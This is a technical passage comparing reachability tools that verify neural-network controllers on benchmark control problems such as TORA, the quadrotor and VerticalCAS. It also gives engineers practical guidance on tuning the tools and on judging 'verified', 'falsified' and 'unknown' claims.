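| TORA, ReLU | nonlinear, 4 | ReLU, 3 × 100 | V 9.0 | V 2.9 | – | V 65.6 |
| TORA, sigmoid | nonlinear, 4 | sigmoid, 3 × 20 | V 4.7 | V 7.1 | V 0.04 | V 0.15 |
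| TORA, ReLU/tanh | nonlinear, 4 | ReLU, 3 × 20, tanh output | V 2.4 | V 5.9 | V 0.04 | V 0.12 |
| Unicycle | nonlinear, 4 | ReLU, 1 × 500 | V 8.0 | V 10.5 | – | V 7.1 |
| VerticalCAS, middle acceleration (4 problems) | discrete time, 3 and the last advisory | ReLU, nine networks of 5 × 20 | 2 V, 2 F, under 0.3 each | 2 V, 2 F, under 0.4 each | – | 2 V, 2 F, under 0.03 each |
| VerticalCAS, worst acceleration (4 problems) | the same | the same | 1 V, 3 F, under 0.2 each | 1 V, 3 F, under 0.3 each | – | – |
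| Single pendulum | nonlinear, 2 | ReLU, 2 × 25 | V 4.1 | V 0.6 | F 0.03 | V 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | nonlinear, 4 | not stated | ? 5.6 | V 67 | – | V 825 |
| Double pendulum, more robust | nonlinear, 4 | not stated | F 5.6 | F 1.2 | – | F 0.4 |
| Airplane | nonlinear, 12 | ReLU, 100, 100 and 20 | F 6.8 | F 6.1 | – | F 1.9 |
| Attitude control | nonlinear, 6 | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | V 5.2 | V 3.2 | F 0.9 | V 7.2 |
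| Quadrotor | nonlinear, 12 | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | V 33 | V 3,466 | – | ?, V* 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | linear, 4 | tanh, 2 × 256 | ? 95 | – | – | ?, V* 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard | nonlinear, 4 | ReLU, 2 × 64, tanh output | V 412 | V 135 | – | ? |
| Navigation, robust | nonlinear, 4 | ReLU, 2 × 64, tanh output | V 2.3 | V 22 | V 33 | V 7.6 |
| CartPole | nonlinear, 4 | not stated | V* 227 | ? 6.5 | – | – |

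Two entries depend on interpretations discussed earlier. CROWN-Reach's "Balancing" result appears under CartPole, and immrax's attitude result follows the competition's table. JuliaReach's results table lists the quadrotor and docking as unknown, but the run times it gives match those for the proofs with smaller initial sets.

The smaller starting sets can be a tiny fraction of the original. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach proved the requirement when the six uncertain variables started within 0.004 of zero instead of 0.4, which is a hundredth of the range for each variable and a trillionth of the volume. The counts below therefore list proofs on smaller sets separately.

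| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown | Verified only on a smaller set | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 13 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

An engineer can infer little about a tool's capabilities from a "no result" entry. JuliaReach has no result for four of the VerticalCAS problems because its custom algorithm always chooses the middle acceleration. VerticalCAS also strongly affects the totals because it supplies eight of the 23 problems. On the other 15, CROWN-Reach gives a definite answer for the full initial set in 13 cases, CORA in 12 and JuliaReach in 11.

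The three tools that analyse the sampled loop agree wherever at least two of them give a definite answer. This makes it less likely that a programming error in one of them affected the results, but it would not reveal a mistake in the benchmark files they all use. immrax's two falsified results do not contradict theirs, because those results are for the continuous-feedback versions.

For each problem except docking and CartPole, at least one tool settles the full initial set. For VerticalCAS, this applies only to the two simplified pilot strategies. The aircraft stays safe under both strategies at a starting climb rate of −19.5 feet per second. However, neither proof covers a pilot who switches between choices, so the original requirement remains open.

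### Reading the run times

No tool is fastest on every problem. Excluding VerticalCAS, there are 13 problems that at least one of the three sampled-control tools (JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and CORA) solves for the full initial set. JuliaReach is fastest on six of these, CROWN-Reach on five and CORA on two. CORA is about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, where CROWN-Reach has to split the initial set, but CROWN-Reach is three times as fast as CORA on the standard navigation controller.

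Whether a tool returns "unknown" also depends on how much computation its developers allowed. CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds on the less robust double pendulum, while CROWN-Reach needed 67 seconds to verify it and JuliaReach needed almost 14 minutes. CORA's result may therefore reflect its settings as much as its method.

The times do not include the work of finding good settings. CORA's developers tuned its parameters for every benchmark. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking. Someone with a new plant would have to find suitable values first, which could take much longer than the final run.

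### What changed from 2025 to 2026

The benchmarks and server stayed the same, so the two years allow a direct comparison of each tool with its earlier version. All four returning tools gave exactly the same answers as in 2025. The main change was JuliaReach's speed:

| Problem | JuliaReach, 2025 | JuliaReach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU | 232 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 2,399 s | 825 s |
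| Single pendulum | 11.1 s | 4.1 s |
| Unicycle | 16.3 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 5.7 s | 7.2 s |
| Navigation, robust | 5.2 s | 7.6 s |
| Docking, smaller initial set | 4.5 s | 7.5 s |

JuliaReach's Taylor-model libraries were rewritten partly because changes in the Julia compiler had slowed the old code, so some of the improvement may be a recovery of lost speed. The last three rows show that JuliaReach also became slower on some problems, although Sasaki and colleagues mention only the speed-ups.

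In 2025, CROWN-Reach took 5.3 seconds for TORA's sigmoid controller and 7.5 seconds for the ReLU/tanh one. In 2026 the order reversed, with times of 7.1 and 5.9 seconds. The report describes no change to CROWN-Reach that would explain this, so run times may vary by roughly this much without any real progress. A difference of a third between two runs of a few seconds is therefore weak evidence that one tool or activation function is faster than another.

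CORA's time to falsify the airplane benchmark rose from 2.7 to 6.8 seconds. CORA looks for violations with random simulations, so chance may partly explain this increase too.

### CLIPPER's comparison in discrete time

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 problems from the 2025 competition. They converted each continuous-time plant to discrete time using forward Euler integration. They used a different computer, with a 16-core processor and a graphics card.

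The table gives run times in seconds. A cross means the tool stopped with an error or computed sets that were too loose, and a dash means it does not support the problem.

| Problem | Requirement holds in discrete time? | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | yes | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | × | 12.0 | 111 |
| TORA, ReLU | yes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | × | 562 | 984 |
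| TORA, sigmoid | no | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | – | – |
| TORA, ReLU/tanh | no | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – | – |
| Unicycle | yes | 79.1 | 13.3 | × | × | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Single pendulum | no | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Airplane | no | 14.6 | × | 61.1 | × | – | – |
| Attitude control | yes | 3.5 | × | 20.0 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Quadrotor | yes | × | × | × | × | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | yes | × | × | × | × | – | – |
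| Navigation, standard | yes | 865 | 265 | × | × | – | – |
| Navigation, robust | yes | 106 | 7.4 | × | × | – | – |
| **Solved** | | **10** | **8** | **7** | **4** | **4** | **4** |
| **Of these, verified** | | **6** | **5** | **3** | **1** | **3** | **3** |

When a requirement does not hold, Akinwande and colleagues count a problem as "solved" if the tool finishes computing the reachable sets. This measures how fast and how tight the calculation is, but the tool has neither verified nor falsified the requirement. The last row counts only proofs, which reduces CLIPPER's lead over CORA from two problems to one.

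An engineer with a faulty controller would usually want a violating trajectory, which is often easier to find than the full set of reachable states. In the competition, CORA and CROWN-Reach each falsified the airplane benchmark in under seven seconds. Both have a cross for it here because Akinwande and colleagues switched off CROWN-Reach's search for violations and did not call the CORA function that includes such a search.

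### How Euler steps changed the problems

Three of the four requirements that fail in this comparison hold for the sampled loop in the competition. Two of those three fail here because of the Euler steps. TORA's sigmoid and ReLU/tanh controllers must bring the cart to a position between −0.1 and 0.2 and a velocity between −0.9 and −0.6. Every point of that goal is within 0.93 of the origin. The cart starts at least 0.86 from the origin, and each Euler step of half a second multiplies that distance by 1.118, apart from a small change due to the arm. After one step the distance is at least 0.94, and it keeps growing because the arm is too weak to reverse the growth. The Euler version therefore misses the goal from every starting state, whatever the controller does.

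In the other TORA row, the results for the ReLU controller conflict with the one-second step the paper gives. As the section on time models showed, a step of that length multiplies the cart's distance from the origin by √2. The cart would leave the permitted range within five steps, even if the arm always pulled against this growth, but the row lists five tools as having verified that it stays inside for 20 steps.

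The tools must therefore have analysed a version with shorter steps. The OvertPoly and OVERTVerify times match those in the earlier OvertPoly paper, which used steps of 0.1 seconds. If CLIPPER's test used steps of that length, its proof also covers only two seconds.

### Why does CROWN-Reach fail on the car?

In the competition, CROWN-Reach verifies cruise control in 2.9 seconds, but in CLIPPER's comparison it is inconclusive. The discretised car is not unsafe, since the other five tools verify it. Akinwande and colleagues do not explain the failure, and several differences between the two tests could have caused it:

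- **Time model.** CROWN-Reach normally uses Flow* to follow a continuous plant. The Euler version is a different system, and the computed sets may grow differently on it.
- **Modification.** CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues changed its source code to apply the Euler formula directly to its Taylor models. They removed only the parts that enclose the motion between steps and describe the result as a standard construction. Even so, CROWN-Reach's own developers did not make this change, and it could contain an error or interact badly with the rest of the tool.
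- **Tuning.** The test used the settings that CROWN-Reach's developers had supplied for the competition. Those settings suit continuous plants and may not suit the modified tool.

The published results are not enough to tell these causes apart. Running the original CROWN-Reach on the continuous car benchmark, using the new computer, would show whether the hardware or installation was a cause. Trying other settings on the modified version would test whether the tuning was a cause.

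The difference also appears on problems other than the car. CROWN-Reach gave definite answers to 11 of these 12 problems in the competition but solved only four here, one of them with a proof. CORA also answered 11 in the competition and solved eight here. CORA has a discrete-time mode and needed no code changes, so such changes cannot explain why it solved fewer problems. On cruise control, Akinwande and colleagues had to use a less precise setting than the one in CORA's competition script, because the original setting made CORA crash partway through.

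Because poorly tuned competitors could distort the results, the evaluators checked every setting against each tool's competition scripts. They found that CORA had been run with one general setting instead of separate ones for each benchmark, so they repeated all of its runs. The new runs produced tighter sets but the same verdicts. The check makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot replace tuning by developers who know how their own tool behaves in discrete time.

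### The choice of problems and tools

Akinwande and colleagues selected the competition benchmarks that CLIPPER supports, so CLIPPER accepts all 12 problems. They left out the double pendulum, CartPole and VerticalCAS, although VerticalCAS is the only competition benchmark defined in discrete time. CORA and CROWN-Reach both solve all eight VerticalCAS problems in the competition, so including those problems could have changed the totals considerably. The comparison also leaves out JuliaReach and NNV.

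But the choice of benchmarks does not favour CLIPPER in every respect. Akinwande and colleagues point out that the suite contains only small controllers that read a few state variables, which suits tools built around the plant. CLIPPER can also split the input ranges of individual neurons, but it never did so in these tests because nearly all the looseness came from the plant. In the first pass, only seven of the 500 neurons in Unicycle's controller were unstable. The tests therefore do not show how well this splitting would work with a large controller.

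Akinwande and colleagues also tested CLIPPER on a car that brakes for an obstacle, with a controller that reads camera images. An earlier study by Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided, and the CLIPPER test covered only those 3,868. The test is useful for seeing whether CLIPPER can extend the earlier results, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods because it leaves out every cell the earlier method had decided.

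The competition's choices also affect how the tools compare. CORA's developers published the set-based training method behind the robust navigation controller, and CORA is the fastest tool on that controller. A tool may also be missing from the competition for reasons unrelated to its quality. POLAR-Express was much faster than CORA and JuliaReach on the small TORA problems in the 2023 comparison by Wang and colleagues, but it has no results in the 2025 or 2026 competition.

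A "verified" entry in either table is useful evidence that the tool can handle that plant, controller and initial set with the settings used. The competition publishes its code, so anyone can repeat the run. The totals are much less useful for predicting how a tool will perform on a new system. There are only twelve benchmarks, they weren't chosen at random from real control problems, and developers have been able to tune their tools to them since 2024. The leading tools also now answer almost all of them, so the totals barely distinguish those tools. Sasaki and colleagues therefore call for harder benchmarks with larger networks, more complex plants or more demanding requirements.

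## Running a tool and judging its answer

An engineer with a new plant has to find good settings before the final run, and can save time by working in a fixed order:

1. Simulate the loop to look for violations.
2. Run the tool once on the whole initial set, without splitting.
3. Find the moment when the computed set starts to grow too fast.
4. Adjust the Taylor order, the error tolerance or the way the tool encloses neurons.
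5. Split the initial set along the state variables that matter.
6. If the proof still fails, shrink the initial set to learn how far the proof reaches.

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach needed very different amounts of work on the competition's quadrotor. Its twelve state variables are three positions, three velocities, three angles and three rotation rates. The positions and velocities each start between −0.4 and 0.4, and the other six variables start at zero. A network with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons controls the quadrotor, acting every 0.1 seconds. It has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there, with a horizon of five seconds.

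### Simulating before proving

The first simulations should check that the tool has loaded the right system. CORA's *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* lists ONNX, NNet, YML and Sherlock among the network formats that CORA can import. After importing a network, an engineer can run a few inputs through both the original and the imported version and compare the outputs. Scaling should be checked too. In TORA, for example, if the model omits the subtraction of 10 from the ReLU controller's output, it describes a different system, and a proof about it doesn't apply to the intended one.

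The search for violations should start at the corners of the initial set. JuliaReach found violations for the airplane and the more robust double pendulum from the corner where every uncertain variable has its highest value. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CROWN-Reach used the same corner for the double pendulum. Random sampling rarely lands near a given corner. With four uncertain variables, only one random point in 10,000 lies in the top tenth of every range, and with six, only one in a million. The quadrotor's initial set has 64 corners, so simulating all of them takes little time.

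A system can be unsafe even if no simulation violates the requirement. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) studied a rover that navigates around obstacles with uncertain position estimates. They ran 10,000 simulations with random estimation errors from every state on a grid. The simulations missed many states from which the worst possible errors lead to a collision.

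### The first run and the first adjustments

For the first run, the engineer gives the tool the whole initial set and moderate settings, then plots the computed range of each state variable over time alongside the simulations. If the simulations stay stable while the computed set grows out of control, as with CORA on the docking spacecraft, the engineer finds the first control period in which the computed set becomes much wider than the simulated states. Later periods only show the consequences of that growth, so the engineer can stop the run there and work on a shorter horizon until the set stays tight.

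Simulations can also help to choose the shape of the computed set. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) applies principal component analysis to sampled trajectories to find the directions in which the states spread most. It then bounds the reachable set along those directions instead of the coordinate axes, which helps reduce the wrapping effect.

The right settings for the plant depend on the purpose of the run as well as the problem. The script in JuliaReach's *Inverted Pendulum* uses an error tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and a Taylor polynomial of order 5 in time to prove the requirement, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ and order 4 to look for a violation.

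It is best to change one setting at a time and keep a change only if it makes the set noticeably smaller. *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* automates some of this tuning for one family of plant methods. But a better plant calculation won't help much if the error comes from the network.

### Telling network error from plant error

A single control period is enough to separate the two. Suppose the computed altitude range is 0.30 wide at some reading. The engineer samples states from the computed set, simulates each for one period, and finds they spread over 0.28. The tool's next set is 0.40 wide, so the tool has added about 0.12 in this period.

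The engineer then replaces the network with a linear formula fitted to its outputs on the same set, and repeats the calculation. A linear formula needs no relaxation, so any error comes from the plant. If the simulated states again spread over 0.28 and the tool now returns 0.29, the plant calculation adds about 0.01, and the network accounts for most of the rest of the error in the first result. If the tool still returns nearly 0.40, the engineer should raise the Taylor order or tighten the tolerance.

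The comparison should use the range of the plant's next state, not just the range of the control input, because the bounds that give the widest input range can also give the tightest next-state range, as they did in the small loop.

Another quick test is to start from a single point. The network's output in the first period is then a single value, apart from rounding, and the computed set stays thin if the tool works well. If the set grows quickly but nearby simulations do not spread apart, the plant calculation is the likely cause. The engineer can also test the plant on its own. JuliaReach provides an example of a quadrotor with twelve state variables and no neural network, in which position and velocity start within 0.1 of zero.

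When the network is the main source of error, changing how the tool encloses the neurons may help. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains that passing linear Taylor models forward through a network encloses each layer without regard to later layers, so the errors accumulate. CROWN's backward calculation often gives much tighter bounds for moderate extra computation. CORA's automatic refinement or robust training, both described earlier, can also help.

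### How pieces multiply

Splitting reduces both kinds of error, but the number of pieces grows quickly:

| Parts per variable | 2 variables | 4 variables | 6 variables | 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 64 | 4,096 | 262,144 | 69 billion |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 million | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |

An engineer should therefore find out which variables are worth splitting, for example by halving the range of one variable, running both halves, and seeing how much narrower the final set becomes. Testing each of the quadrotor's six uncertain variables this way takes 12 runs, while halving all six at once takes 64.

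The starting set can be split into boxes of different sizes. For the single pendulum, JuliaReach cuts the starting angle at 1.1 and 1.16 and the starting speed at 0.09, 0.145 and 0.18, which gives 12 boxes. The smallest box is at the highest angle and speed, the corner from which immrax's simulation missed the deadline under continuous feedback. A uniform grid of boxes that small would need 120.

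*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Poly. Zonotopes* (2022), which describes CORA's method, notes that verifiers that rely on splitting usually combine it with very fast, rough bounds. If each piece takes a long time, computing a tighter enclosure is often a better use of that time than splitting into more pieces.

### The quadrotor and the double pendulum

CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds (almost 58 minutes), even though it analysed the pieces in parallel. At the same rate, it would have taken about ten days if each of the six uncertain variables had been divided into eight parts.

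If the factors follow the order of the state variables, CROWN-Reach cut each position coordinate into eight parts and one velocity into two. These cuts suggest where it lost precision. The right-hand side of the plant's equations contains the velocities, angles and rotation rates but not the position, so horizontal position can affect the altitude only through the network, which reads all twelve variables. Cutting the two horizontal coordinates multiplies the number of pieces by 64, so CROWN-Reach's developers probably needed those cuts to tighten the bounds on the network. A test run with both horizontal coordinates fixed at zero would show how much they matter.

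JuliaReach's 9.5-second proof covers only a hundredth of the original range in each of the six uncertain variables. Covering the original set with pieces of that size would take 100⁶ = 10¹² runs, or about 300,000 years if run one after another.

The small starting set is also much easier to verify. The goal band for the altitude is 0.12 wide, so a starting range 0.008 wide can grow to 15 times its width and still fit, while the full range of 0.8 has to shrink to less than a sixth of its width. JuliaReach's success on the small set therefore does not show that the tool can track how the controller brings widely separated starting altitudes together.

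The tested size is a round number, so the limit of JuliaReach's method may be larger. An engineer could find it by bisection. If the proof works at 1 percent of the original range and fails at 100 percent, the next run would use 10 percent, then about 3 or 30 percent depending on the result. Four such runs locate the limit to within a factor of 1.4. Shrinking one variable's range at a time would also show which uncertainty is too large for the tool.

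The code can also differ from the written requirement. The quadrotor script published by JuliaReach compares only the last computed set with the goal band, so it proves where the altitude is at the end of the five seconds, but not that it entered the band earlier and stayed there. Without a deadline for entering the band, this is a possible but weak reading of the requirement.

The less robust double pendulum has only four state variables, each starting between 1 and 1.3. Its controller has two hidden layers of 25 ReLU neurons, according to JuliaReach's *Inverted Two-Link Pendulum*.

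| Tool | Parts per variable (two angles, two speeds) | Pieces | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 | 225 | 67 s | verified |
| JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 | 72 | 825 s | verified |
| CORA | not stated | not stated | 5.6 s | unknown |

CROWN-Reach split the angles more finely than the speeds, while JuliaReach did the opposite. The best way to split a problem therefore depends on the tool. JuliaReach used a third as many pieces but took 12 times as long, averaging 11 seconds per piece. If it analysed them one after another, as it did for TORA, a parallel version might finish in well under a minute on the competition's 64-core server.

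### What "unknown" and "falsified" mean

An "unknown" result is not evidence that a system is unsafe. CORA returned "unknown" for the double pendulum, but two other tools proved that the same system meets the requirement.

A tool's message can make an undecided result look worse than it is. JuliaReach's quadrotor script prints that the property "may be violated" when a proof fails, and the double pendulum script prints that the property "may be satisfied" when a search for a violation fails. Both messages mean "unknown". In CORA, the function that tests whether one set contains another used to return "false" both when the set was not contained and when the test was inconclusive. According to the release notes for CORA v2026 (2025), the function now also returns a certificate that distinguishes the two cases. A script written for an older version may still report an undecided test as a violation.

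"Falsified" is a stronger result, but how strong depends on the tool. CORA and JuliaReach confirm a violation with set-based computation, whereas CROWN-Reach needs only a simulation that shows it.

The difference between a simulation and a set-based check matters most when the violation is small. If a simulation with an error of about 0.000001 leaves the safe set by 0.1, few engineers would insist on a set-based check, but they should if it leaves by only 0.00001. A quick test is to repeat the simulation with a much smaller time step and see whether the violation stays the same size. VerticalCAS moves in discrete steps, so its simulation has rounding error but no integration error.

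A falsified result also depends on the exact requirement. JuliaReach's published script falsifies the less robust double pendulum, although JuliaReach verified it in the competition. The script requires all four variables to stay between −1 and 1.7, and the violation occurs within 0.2 seconds. The 2026 competition allows −1.7 to 2. The initial set and control period are the same, so the wider limits appear to explain the opposite results.

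### Model error and sensor noise

A "verified" result applies only to the plant equations, initial set and horizon in the file. The quadrotor's equations assume a mass of 1.4 kilograms and a basic thrust that exactly balances its weight. If the real quadrotor is 1 percent heavier, the same thrust lets it accelerate downwards at about 0.1 metres per second squared. Without any correction, it would sink 1.2 metres in five seconds, ten times the width of the goal band. The controller will correct some of this, but the proof does not show how much.

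The remedy is to include such uncertainties in the model. *Manual v2026* (Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues) lists uncertain inputs and parameters among the features CORA supports, so an engineer can enter a range of masses or a bounded wind force. CORA v2026 can also fit a model to recorded data and check *reachset conformance*, meaning that the recorded behaviour lies within the model's reachable sets. The check covers only what was recorded, so a model that conforms to flights in calm air may be wrong in a storm. Larger uncertainties also widen the computed sets, so a proof that worked for the exact model may fail.

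Sensor noise needs separate treatment because it changes the network's input without changing the plant's state. Lin and colleagues model it by giving the controller the true state plus a bounded error. They found that the taxiing aircraft described earlier, starting on the centreline, stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the estimation errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68 percent of those observed in simulated images. With bounds that cover 99.7 percent, the same controller is unsafe, although other settings of its two gains are still safe.

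This result is more informative than a plain "verified" because it shows how much error the controller can tolerate and how narrow that margin can be. Errors fell outside the bounds for 0.32 percent of test images, and real cameras may produce larger errors than the simulator.

Lin and colleagues use *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which solves an equation on a grid of states to find where the worst errors lead to failure. On a rover with three state variables, NNV's sets of potentially unsafe states were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those from this method. For the quadrotor, the grid would be too large to use, since 100 points in each of twelve dimensions make 10²⁴ points. With a set-based tool, the engineer can instead enlarge the network's input set by the sensor error. An altitude error of ±1 cm would be wider than the whole range of starting altitudes in JuliaReach's small initial set.

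### Rounding and bugs

Rounding errors can affect both the verifier and the deployed controller. A verifier can protect its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but not all tools have done so. The 2016 CORA manual states that the tool's interval arithmetic ignores errors from finite machine precision, and recommends buying a separate package if they matter. Anyone who relies on CORA for a proof with a tiny margin should check how the current version handles these errors. Double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, so rounding is unlikely to change the result when the margin is a centimetre and the set does not grow much.

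Rounding in the deployed controller is a separate problem that a more precise verifier does not solve. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that verifiers analyse the network as a mathematical function, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of additions can change the result. In single precision, for instance, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The order may differ between processors, or between runs on the same processor.

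*No Soundness in the Real World* mainly considers attackers who design a network to misbehave only on certain hardware. *TAO* (2025) warns more broadly that proofs based on real numbers can certify networks that fail in floating-point arithmetic. In a small, honestly trained controller, the deployed output will usually differ only slightly from the exact one. An engineer can account for this difference by bounding it and adding the bound to the control input as an uncertainty in every period.

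The verifier may also contain bugs. CORA's tutorial describes it as a toolbox for the "prototypical design" of reachability algorithms, and the v2026 release notes mention several bug fixes and new unit tests. Such fixes are normal for research software, but a proof from an older version may depend on code that has since changed.

Simulations also provide a simple check, because every simulated state should lie inside the computed set for that moment. If one lies outside by more than the simulation's error, there is a mistake in the tool, the model or the settings. A second tool that uses a different method gives stronger evidence if both tools analyse the same system from correct files.

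### Checklist for a verification claim

Someone who receives a claim that a controller is "verified" can ask for the files and check these points:

- Is the verified network the one that will run on the device, with the same scaling of inputs and outputs?
- Which forces, delays and disturbances do the plant's equations leave out? Are the mass and other parameters exact values or ranges?
- Does the model use the real control period, and does the proof cover the time between readings?
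- What is the initial set, in physical units? If the developers shrank it, by how much did they shrink each variable, and can the real system start outside it?
- If they split it, do the pieces cover the whole set, and did the tool verify every piece?
- What does the script actually check? A requirement that says "always" needs a check at every moment, not just at the end.
- How long is the horizon, and what is supposed to keep the system safe afterwards?
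- How large a sensor error does the proof allow, and what data support that figure?
- Which version, mode and settings did the developers use? Does the tool account for rounding, and is the guarantee absolute or only statistical?
- Can someone else repeat the run from the published files, and has a second tool confirmed it?

When developers report that a controller is "falsified", they should give the starting state, the time and size of the violation, and the result of a set-based check. When they report "unknown", they should give the settings, the computing time and the period in which the set began to grow, so that the next engineer knows where to continue.
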